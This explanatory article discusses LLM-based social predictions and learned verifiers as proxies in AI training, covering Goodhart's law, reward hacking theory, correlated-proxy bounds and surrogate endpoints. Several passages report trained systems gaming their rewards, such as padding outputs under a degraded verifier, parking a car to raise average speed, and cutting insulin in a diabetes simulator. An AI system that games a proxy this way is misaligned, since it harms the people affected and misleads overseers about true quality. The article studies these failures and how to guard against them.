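# Social predictions as training and evaluation signals for AI systems

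## Measuring an outcome and predicting it

In AI development, a social prediction is an estimate of how people will respond to something, such as a public health message, a tax policy or a chatbot's answer, made without observing their response. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, have made these estimates inexpensive. A researcher can describe a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio to a model, show it a message and ask how she would answer a survey question about it, then do the same for a thousand other invented people, known as simulated participants. A model can also act as a simulated user, playing the customer in a conversation with a support chatbot and rating the chatbot at the end. Developers use the resulting numbers to choose messages, grade systems and train new ones, usually arguing that such predictions have matched real responses in the past.

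A score used to grade a model's output can be a measurement or a prediction. Suppose a language model writes a program that sorts dates, and the program passes 90 of 100 tests. This score is a measurement, because a computer ran the program on 100 lists of dates and compared each output with the correct order. Now suppose another model reads a draft text message about vaccination and forecasts that it will raise people's stated intention to get vaccinated by 9 percentage points. Both scores took seconds to produce and either could serve as a grade, but the second is a prediction. The model computed it from the wording of the message and regularities in its training text, without measuring any reader's intention, so the forecast would be the same even if every recipient later deleted the message unread.

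The target is the outcome the designer wants, such as a program that sorts dates correctly or people getting vaccinated. A proxy is any quantity that stands in for the target. A verifier is a procedure that scores a system's output, such as the test suite or the forecasting model. A verifier's score is a correlational signal if it has tracked the target in past cases but doesn't measure it in the current one. A score becomes a reward when a training procedure adjusts the system to raise it, as in reinforcement learning.

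For a message, the target is usually a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to the average outcome compared with a control condition. If 12% of people who receive the message get vaccinated, compared with 9% of a similar group who do not receive it, the effect is 3 percentage points. Researchers often summarise the accuracy of many such forecasts with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. It ignores scale, so forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. The economist Bickley notes that the language model GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice their real size.

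### Could the score rise while the target stays still?

Psychologists faced this problem early because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test score. They contrasted this with a tradition that relied on correlations between the score and other variables. If the forecast for the vaccination message correlates with what readers later say, that is because the wording influences the readers and is also an input to the model. The readers' response does not cause the forecast, so the forecast is not a valid measure of that response under the causal definition.

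A practical way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the score could rise without any change in the target. The forecast could, because a rewrite full of phrases that the model associates with persuasive writing will raise the score whether or not it persuades any readers. The test suite's result depends on how the program behaves, but a program that can't sort could still pass if it contains the expected answers to those hundred lists. This question is stricter than the criterion of Borsboom and colleagues because it covers what else can affect the score, as well as whether the target does.

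Measuring is therefore a matter of degree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner as domains in which a program can check correctness automatically. It treats these checks as free of the errors that a learned scorer makes, except that incorrect solutions can pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, makes the more careful claim that such rewards are hard to game when the proxy equals the goal. A game of chess meets this condition if the designer wants the program to win. Unit tests only sample a program's behaviour, and the sample can be thin. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has three tests per task; *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares it with an extended version that has roughly a hundred.

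Scoring a response with a rubric can involve both measuring and predicting, depending on the criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes "semi-verifiable" rewards, for which a judge, typically another language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list. Each criterion has a weight, negative if it describes something bad, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total positive weight. A judge can check, with some errors, whether a response "tells the user to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days" by reading it. Whether it "reassures the user" depends on the user's reaction, which a judge who has only the text must predict. Reward models, which learn from human ratings to score whole answers, always predict. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned verifiers below checks that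 run code or a physical experiment, because the soundness of learned verifiers is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

The degree also depends on the designer's target. The date-sorting tests come close to measuring whether the program sorts dates. If the designer wants the users of a calendar app to stop missing appointments, the same tests are a proxy, and perhaps a poor one.

### Noise and bias

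Experiments on people can also give wrong results, which is one argument for using predictions. In a trial with 100 people in each group, about 10% of whom get vaccinated, the standard error of the difference between the groups (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 4 percentage points. A message that truly raises vaccination by 2 points could easily appear to raise it by 6 points or lower it by 2. For a single message, a good forecast may well be closer to the true effect than the trial's result.

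The two errors behave differently as data accumulate. In a randomised trial, the error comes from which people happen to be assigned to each group. It averages to zero over many repetitions, so the estimate is unbiased. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error falls from 4 points to 0.4. In a simulation, suppose each participant's answer equals the real person's answer plus some error. The simulated treatment effect is then the true effect plus the average error in the treated group minus the average error in the control group. If the errors are the same in both groups, they cancel, and the forecast is right even though every individual answer is wrong. If the model overestimates the answers of people who have seen a persuasive message, the errors do not cancel, and adding simulated participants makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

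Even highly accurate predictions can bias an estimate. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) give the example of donations and political affiliation. If predictions are correct on average but slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other, they distort the estimated difference between the parties. The paper also cites a simulation by Egami and others in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that treated these labels as real data had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

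Surveys of real people can fail in the same way, and one case had an outside benchmark. In the spring of 2021 a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared it with official counts and found that by May it put uptake 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with more care, was 4.2 points off. They break the error of a survey average into three factors:

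error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the outcome in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's outcome and whether the survey records that person's answer. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. With about 255 million adults, 250,000 respondents, and roughly half the population vaccinated, a ρ of only 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points. A random sample of ten people has a standard error of about the same size.

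Even the survey's comparisons were only partly right. Its error grew from January to May, so it also got the trend wrong. Its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one in March, though the agreement was much better by May. A simulated sample offers even less protection against error. In Bradley and colleagues' formula, the error falls to zero when the sample size n reaches the population size N, because everyone has then answered. A simulated census of the whole country would still contain only the model's predictions, so its error could remain.

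Verifiers used in training show the same contrast. As *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* explains, random errors in a reward average out, and earlier work found that training tolerates them in up to 15% of cases with little loss. A weak test suite instead accepts the same wrong program every time, so training keeps rewarding that program.

### From a predicted answer to a person's welfare

A forecast of survey answers is usually several steps removed from the outcome people care about. The predicted answer is a proxy for the answer a person would give, which is a proxy for what the person then does, which is a proxy for whether the person is better off. A fairly strong correlation at each step does not guarantee a strong correlation between the first step and the last. If A correlates with B at 0.7 and B with C at 0.7, the correlation between A and C can be anything from just below 0 to 1.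 Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns against assuming that correlation is transitive and gives school grades as an example. Grades correlate with success in college, and easier classes raise a student's grades, but easier classes do not lead to success in college.

How well a predicted answer matches a real one depends on the model, and Bickley expects trouble with emerging issues and with groups that online text represents poorly. But even real survey answers can differ from what people later do. *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Chang, Jacobson et al., 2021) reports a mid-2021 experiment with unvaccinated members of a public health plan in Contra Costa County, California. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three videos or to none, asked how likely the person was to get vaccinated within 30 days, and then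 checked the state's immunisation registry. People in the control group put their chances at 34.1% on average, but 8.82% of them got a dose. A video in which physicians discussed the vaccine's safety raised stated intentions by 5.5 points, and one on the consequences of staying unvaccinated raised them by 8.6, but neither detectably raised vaccinations.

Intentions may still carry some information. Respondents whose stated intentions were 10 points higher had a vaccination rate 1.5 points higher. At that rate, an extra 8.6 points of intention would correspond to about 1.3 points of vaccination, an effect the trial could not rule out because it could exclude only effects above 1.6 points. But a verifier that scored videos by stated intentions would have scored the video about consequences highest, although that video's estimated effect on vaccinations was not positive.

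*Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch on a far larger scale, in three trials of booster reminders with 314,824 patients. Messages with added information raised intentions in an online experiment, and experts forecast that offering the booster together with a flu shot would help. In the field, neither detectably increased vaccinations more than a simple reminder, which did increase them. The reason may be that a reminder helps people who already intend to go but would otherwise forget or who find booking a nuisance, and a question about intentions hardly captures that effect. An earlier trial, *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, likewise found that text reminders worked and that adding an information video did not improve on them.

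An increase in people's intentions to get vaccinated sometimes leads to more vaccinations. *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* reports that in rural Ghana an offer of cash raised intentions from 71% to 81% and raised vaccinations, which the researchers verified, by 6.3 percentage points. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Sweden a payment of about $24 increased uptake, whereas nudges raised intentions without a significant rise in vaccinations. In Contra Costa County, payments of $10 and $50 did not increase vaccinations. How closely behaviour follows intentions seems to vary with place and population, and it can't be determined from the survey alone.

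Behaviour can also diverge from welfare. Manheim notes that if a school rewards attendance, pupils may come to class but sleep there. He adds that people often disagree about the goal itself. Education is expected to prepare students for jobs, make them curious, make them good citizens and give them satisfying lives, and these aims can conflict. Such disagreement casts doubt on Borsboom and colleagues' first condition, that the attribute being measured exists.

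### What a check on real outcomes establishes

Researchers can test a forecasting model against real people's responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, then tested them on studies absent from the training data. Their strongest model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the real responses in those studies. Because the predictions were scored against real outcomes, this test verifies the model as a predictor.

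The model can predict accurately on the test and still be a poor verifier of whatever someone later optimises against it. The test covers messages and questions that social scientists wrote to study people. Hullman and colleagues explain that a researcher can extend measured accuracy to new cases if the tested cases are a random sample from a defined population that includes the new ones. A system that learns to write messages with high forecasts draws from a different population, and among messages with the same real effect, it favours those whose effect the model overestimates.

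### Four uses of a score

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process selects or trains outputs to score well. A developer who screens ideas applies little. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who simulate a planned study to find confusing instructions or pick the most promising design before running it with people. A forecast that is too high leads to one disappointing trial, but one that is too low may do more harm, because the researchers drop the idea without testing it and never discover the error. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) also keeps the human experiment and uses the predictions to make its estimates more precise.

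Ranking candidates by their forecasts applies more optimization pressure, and the pressure grows with the number of candidates. Someone who generates a thousand messages and sends the public the one with the highest forecast, without first testing it on people, is selecting for forecasts that are too high as well as for good messages.

If a simulated user rates a chatbot once, after the developers have stopped changing it, the rating cannot have shaped the chatbot. The rating itself must still be accurate, because people will read "87% of users satisfied" as a fact about users. Even a bias that would not change how chatbots rank against each other can make that claim false. However, developers seldom grade only once. If they rate twenty versions and release the one with the highest rating, they are ranking candidates, and the ratings affect which chatbot is released.

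Training applies the most pressure, because it repeatedly adjusts the system towards higher scores and can lead it to outputs that no one considered when checking the verifier. In most settings nobody can see this happen, since the true quality is unknown. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) trained against deliberately degraded verifiers in a setting they built so that true quality could be computed exactly. With one of these verifiers, the score finished at 0.940, while the true quality of the outputs on 96 held-out episodes fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The system had learned to pad its outputs. The drop is modest and the test set small, but a developer who saw only the degraded verifier's score would have thought the run had succeeded.

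## What optimisation does to a correlation

A health agency has 100 draft messages and a model that forecasts how much each would raise vaccination. The agency sends out the draft with the highest forecast. In the simplest case, the forecasts and the true effects are jointly normal, meaning each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud with no bends or stray points. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a draft with forecast p has an expected true effect of r × p, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects.

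The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft's expected true effect is r × 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.13 if r is 0.85 and 0.75 if r is 0.3. If the drafts' true effects average 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1 point, the agency can expect about 4.1 points with the better model and 2.75 with the weaker one. Even a correlation of 0.3 helps on average, but the chosen draft is then worse than the average draft about one time in five.

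Each extra candidate raises the expected maximum by less, from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 candidates to only 3.85 for 10,000. In a post on the mathematics of this procedure, known as best-of-n sampling, OpenAI measures optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier optimisation has made each output, then average over the optimised system's outputs. The result is in units called nats. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for 100 candidates. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on summaries typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

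Selection also raises anything else that correlates with the forecast. Suppose the forecast has a correlation of 0.2 with how misleading a draft is. The chosen draft is then 0.2 × 2.51 = 0.50 standard deviations more misleading than average. It has about a 6.4% chance of being more than 2 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3% for all drafts. Benefit and harm grow in proportion as n rises, so adding candidates never improves the ratio between them. With r = 0.3, an agency that weighs a standard deviation of harm 1.5 times as heavily as one of benefit gains nothing by selecting, and it cannot tell this from r alone.

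### Noise in the winning score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

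Regressional Goodhart already occurs in the bell-curve case. A score is the target plus some noise, and the highest scores tend to have a lot of both. With r = 0.3, the winning forecast is 2.51 standard deviations above average but its true effect is only 0.75 above, so the other 1.76 is error. The correlation is also weaker among the top tenth of drafts by forecast, where an overall correlation of 0.85 falls to about 0.55 and one of 0.3 falls to 0.13. Manheim gives the example of height and basketball skill, which are correlated in the population, although the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people.

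Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. These claims are compatible because the correction changes the forecasts without changing their ranking. In the bell-curve case, it multiplies each standardised forecast by r, so the agency plans for 2.75 points instead of 4.5 but still chooses the same draft.

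### Rare, large errors

The assumption that forecast errors follow a bell curve matters. Compare two forecasting models, both with r = 0.71. The steady model makes an error on every draft, drawn from a bell curve. The erratic model is exactly right on 99% of drafts and overrates a random 1% by 10 standard deviations, perhaps because of a phrase that it scores far too high. The table gives the expected true effect, in standard deviations, of the draft with the highest forecast.

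| Candidates | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 1.5 |

Although a check on the correlation would rate the two models equal, the erratic one does better with 10 drafts, because a batch that small seldom includes a draft it misjudges. With 100 drafts, the batch includes at least one such draft 63% of the time, and the model picks it whatever its real effect. With 1,000, there are about ten, and the model picks the best of them, so the result partly recovers.

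The recovery depends on the error never exceeding 10. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) modelled the score as true value plus an independent error and studied how the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of unselected outputs, because a very high score usually comes from one enormous error. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound, because a very high score usually combines a good output with a lucky error.

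El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Light tails do not suffice if the error depends on how good the output is. Kwa and colleagues offer an example in which true values follow a bell curve and the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality. The proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but its errors on the middling ones, those within 1 standard deviation of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is about 0.52. Yet almost every extreme score belongs to a middling output, so hard selection never gets the average true value above 1. (The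 paper puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the winners crowd towards the upper edge of the middling band.)

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the scores that two openly available reward models gave to 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 outputs of a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one of the random-text results was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, on inputs that the chat model was extremely unlikely to write. This is mildly reassuring about models that rate text, at least small ones, but it is little evidence about models that forecast what people will do. Other researchers have nevertheless seen quality fall when they optimise hard against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the models' errors depend on quality.

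### Candidates unlike the old ones

A developer has to measure r on some collection of drafts, and optimisation may produce drafts unlike any of them. Suppose that putting s statistics into a message changes vaccination by s − 0.1s² percentage points. Past messages contained between none and three statistics, and in that range the number of statistics correlates with the effect at 0.99. A forecasting model that learned "more is better" would score well on past data. But the true effect peaks at five statistics and falls to zero at ten, and a message with fifteen would lower vaccination by 7.5 points.

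This is extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two sources of it. One is a model that is too simple, as in the example, where the missing curve matters only outside the range of the data. The other is a change in the relationship itself, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register and its readings come out too low. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

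The true outcome can also rise and then fall when the proxy stays equally accurate. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) built small simulated worlds, paired each true reward with a series of proxies that resembled it less and less, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. Because the worlds and rewards were random, that figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

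The paper's explanation is geometric. Each possible policy (a rule for how to act in each situation) is a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it raises both rewards until the path hits a face of the solid. The path then has to follow the face, which may lower the true reward. Similarly, a writer can at first make a text message both clearer and more vivid, but once it reaches the length limit, making it more vivid may make it less clear.

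### Changing the score without changing the outcome

Editing a draft is an intervention, so it can break a correlation that would have been reliable for choosing among existing drafts. For example, past messages that quoted a named doctor may have done well because experienced teams wrote them carefully and sent them at good times. An agency that picks old messages with a doctor's name also gets the careful writing and good timing. A program that inserts a doctor's name into a poor draft raises the forecast but may not make the message more effective.

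Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. Manheim's example is a classroom where students near the front get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on a step between the two, and on the metric itself. Teaching general test-taking skills intervenes on a shared cause, since it raises scores on two correlated exams and makes each score a weaker predictor of the other.

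Forecasts made from the wording alone can have this problem. Many edits help, such as deleting a confusing sentence, and a model may predict that correctly. But r can't be used to distinguish these edits from cosmetic ones. An experiment can tell them apart by sending some people a message with the doctor's name and others the same message without it.

### People who adapt to the score

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with goals of their own. Say the agency buys drafts from a contractor who also wants to advertise a private clinic. If the contractor learns which phrases the forecasting model overrates, he can put them into every draft that mentions the clinic, and the agency's selection will favour the advertisements. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the agent needs no power over the final choice and looks for items that both serve his goal and have a large error in the regulator's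 metric.

A regulator can also create the problem by paying for the metric. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Readers of a message may adapt too. A claim that only a few appointments are left may work until people have received it every week for a year. If a model is trained only on responses to the first message, its training data doesn't cover how people respond to the fiftieth.

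Manheim suggests several remedies, including secret metrics, random weights, a mixture of measures and a minimum standard in place of a score to maximise. Secrecy can reduce trust when the participants are people. It also does little against a training procedure, which can optimise a metric without a description of it because every output receives a score. A minimum standard still helps in training because it limits how far the procedure pushes the score.

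### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how a system optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together.

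The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on the proxy and 1 true point. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days earns 0.9 points on the proxy and 1.9 true points. Switching from the second routine to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The same trick works whenever two policies tie on the proxy but differ in true reward, because a small change in probabilities can give the worse one the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove that, over all policies that may act at random, and unless the true reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and so useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, which amounts to a rescaled true reward. If the set of policies is finite, more useful proxies exist. *Imperfect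 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result in corrected form, with the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

This standard is deliberately strict. A proxy fails it if one bad pair of policies exists, even if no realistic training run would move between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens their conclusion, and call for work on proxies that are safe under limited optimisation.

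### A correlation tied to a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that a designer usually picks a proxy that tracks the goal under some ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind, which they call the base policy. For a chatbot, the base policy is the model before optimisation. A proxy is r-correlated if the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

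Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does this. A draft can therefore earn less true reward than the proxy predicted without being a case of hacking, as when the prediction is 4.5 points, the true reward is 2.75 and the average draft earns 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts this definition, describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

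In one of their examples, a program controls a few of the cars on a simulated motorway. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. A program trained only on speed parked a car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway then never had to slow down for merging cars, but everyone behind the parked car waited indefinitely.

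Their main result, Theorem 5.1, bounds how badly things can go:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The true gain is the optimised policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. The proxy gain is the same quantity for the proxy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the optimised policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. To compute it, one divides each state-action pair's frequency under the optimised policy by its frequency under the base policy, subtracts 1, and averages the results, weighting each pair by its frequency under the optimised policy. It is zero if behaviour has not changed.

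The proof starts by splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus a leftover, with both rewards in standard units. Under the base policy, the leftover has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the frequencies can move the leftover's average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.56 × √χ² for r = 0.85 and 0.15 × √χ² for r = 0.3. This maximum is lower for the weaker proxy despite the division by r.

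The theorem also applies to the agency's drafts. For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With bell-curve forecasts and r = 0.85, choosing the best of 10 drafts guarantees a true gain of about 0.53 standard deviations. The guarantee lasts until about 30 drafts, but with r = 0.3 it fails at three. With r = 0.85 and 100 drafts, the penalty is 3.70 against a proxy gain of 2.51, so the theorem guarantees no gain, although the earlier calculation gave an expected gain of 2.13. That calculation assumed well-behaved errors, whereas the theorem allows any errors consistent with r, including errors concentrated among the drafts the search selects.

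The theorem also covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does, so it does not apply to a policy that writes a kind of message the base policy never writes. For any r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which both rewards could improve but the bound never rises above zero. Using the bound also requires knowing r, which takes real outcomes for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. For learned reward models, Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if the mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.8.

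### Which kind of change to penalise

The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²)√χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. Chatbot developers already use a penalty, but usually on the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend changing both the divergence and what it compares.

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, and chi-squared divergence with the ratio itself. An output that has become 1,000 times more common contributes about 7 per occurrence to the KL divergence and 999 to the chi-squared. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the base policy. For example, a policy might match the base policy except that roughly once in every t outputs it produces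 one with a score above t. This raises the average score by about 1 however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The chi-squared divergence instead keeps growing with t, provided that the scores have a finite variance.

Comparing a policy's actions with the base policy's can be misleading because small differences add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a policy for saving money on insulin. The policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, which kept its action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r there is an environment in which a policy scores well under a penalty on actions and still earns less true reward than the base policy. A penalty on the states the policy visits would register the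 abnormal glucose levels.

The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, because the reply cannot affect which prompt comes next. In a long conversation, a reply can affect later prompts, so the comparisons can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this difference to matter when developers train systems over many turns, as they do when training with simulated users.

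They tested the idea in four realistic environments and a toy grid. In a simulated pandemic, a program set lockdown rules and the proxy left out the political consequences. In the chatbot environment, a small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one served as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in each realistic environment. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

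| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In all four environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty gave worse results than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in every environment. The penalty on actions helped little or not at all in the pandemic and diabetes environments, but came close to the chi-squared penalty in traffic. For the chatbot, the two penalties had similar medians. When another language model compared the replies with the base policy's, however, one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the time, while every chi-squared run won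 at least 52%.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the table uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward for each penalty. A developer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the coefficient that way. In the traffic simulator, halving the best chi-squared coefficient barely changed the median, but the spread across runs grew so much that at least one run must have collapsed. At a quarter of the best coefficient, the median was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

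### What to find out besides r

A developer with an r of 0.85 still needs to know which outputs it was measured on and how far optimisation has moved the system away from them. For best-of-n, the number of candidates gives this distance, and for a trained model, training software can estimate it. The developer also needs to know how the proxy errs among its highest scores, whether the edits that raise the score also change the outcome, which harms rise with the score, and who can learn to exploit it. The developer can't work out any of these from r, and most require observing people.

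One trial can cover several of them. The agency could send randomly chosen unoptimised drafts to 40,000 people and randomly chosen winners from the optimiser to another 40,000. If about 10% of people get vaccinated, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. Under the bell-curve assumptions, with r = 0.3 and true effects that have a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-100 winners should do 0.75 points better, which the trial would probably detect. A much smaller difference would show that an assumption had failed, but not which one. The agency could also count complaints in both groups to see whether a harm had risen.

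Pooling the messages requires far fewer people than testing each winner separately. At 40,000 people per message, separate tests of twenty winners would take 800,000 people, plus a control group. But the pooled result applies only to the optimiser that produced those winners. If the agency generates ten times as many drafts, or trains its model for another month, the new winners may differ from anything in the trial.

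## When a prediction can stand in for an outcome

A cancer trial that counts deaths can take years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. Statisticians call the quicker measurement a surrogate. A forecast of how people will respond to a message is likewise a surrogate for their actual response, and the theory of surrogates gives conditions under which using the forecast yields the right treatment effect.

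In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for an outcome. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, treated and untreated people must have the same distribution of outcomes. For example, if a drug shrinks tumours, patients whose tumours have halved must survive equally long whether or not they took the drug. The criterion fails if the drug also damages the heart, because treated patients will then die sooner than untreated patients with equally small tumours. When the criterion holds, a drug that doesn't change the surrogate cannot affect survival either.

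Checking Prentice's criteria requires survival data for both treated and untreated patients, which researchers had hoped to do without. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide to planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### When intentions rise and purchases fall

A company tries a high-pressure sales pitch on half of its customers. The pitch raises purchase intention by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of intention adds 0.3 purchases per customer over the next year. But the pitch also makes customers trust the company less, which costs 0.5 purchases. The overall effect is:

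0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.2 purchases per customer

Intention and purchases still correlate positively. Within each half of the customers, those who score a point higher on intention make 0.3 more purchases on average. If the company pools the two halves, the correlation stays positive as long as the standard deviation of intention within each half is above about 0.4 points, which is very likely on a ten-point scale. Even if the correlation within each half were perfect, the pitch would still reduce purchases by 0.2 per customer.

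The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

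The paradox can occur even if the treatment has no side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example from Chen and others, in which a heart drug affects survival only by changing the heartbeat. The patients belong to two groups that doctors cannot tell apart.

| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70% of patients) |
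|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with an irregular heartbeat | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% |

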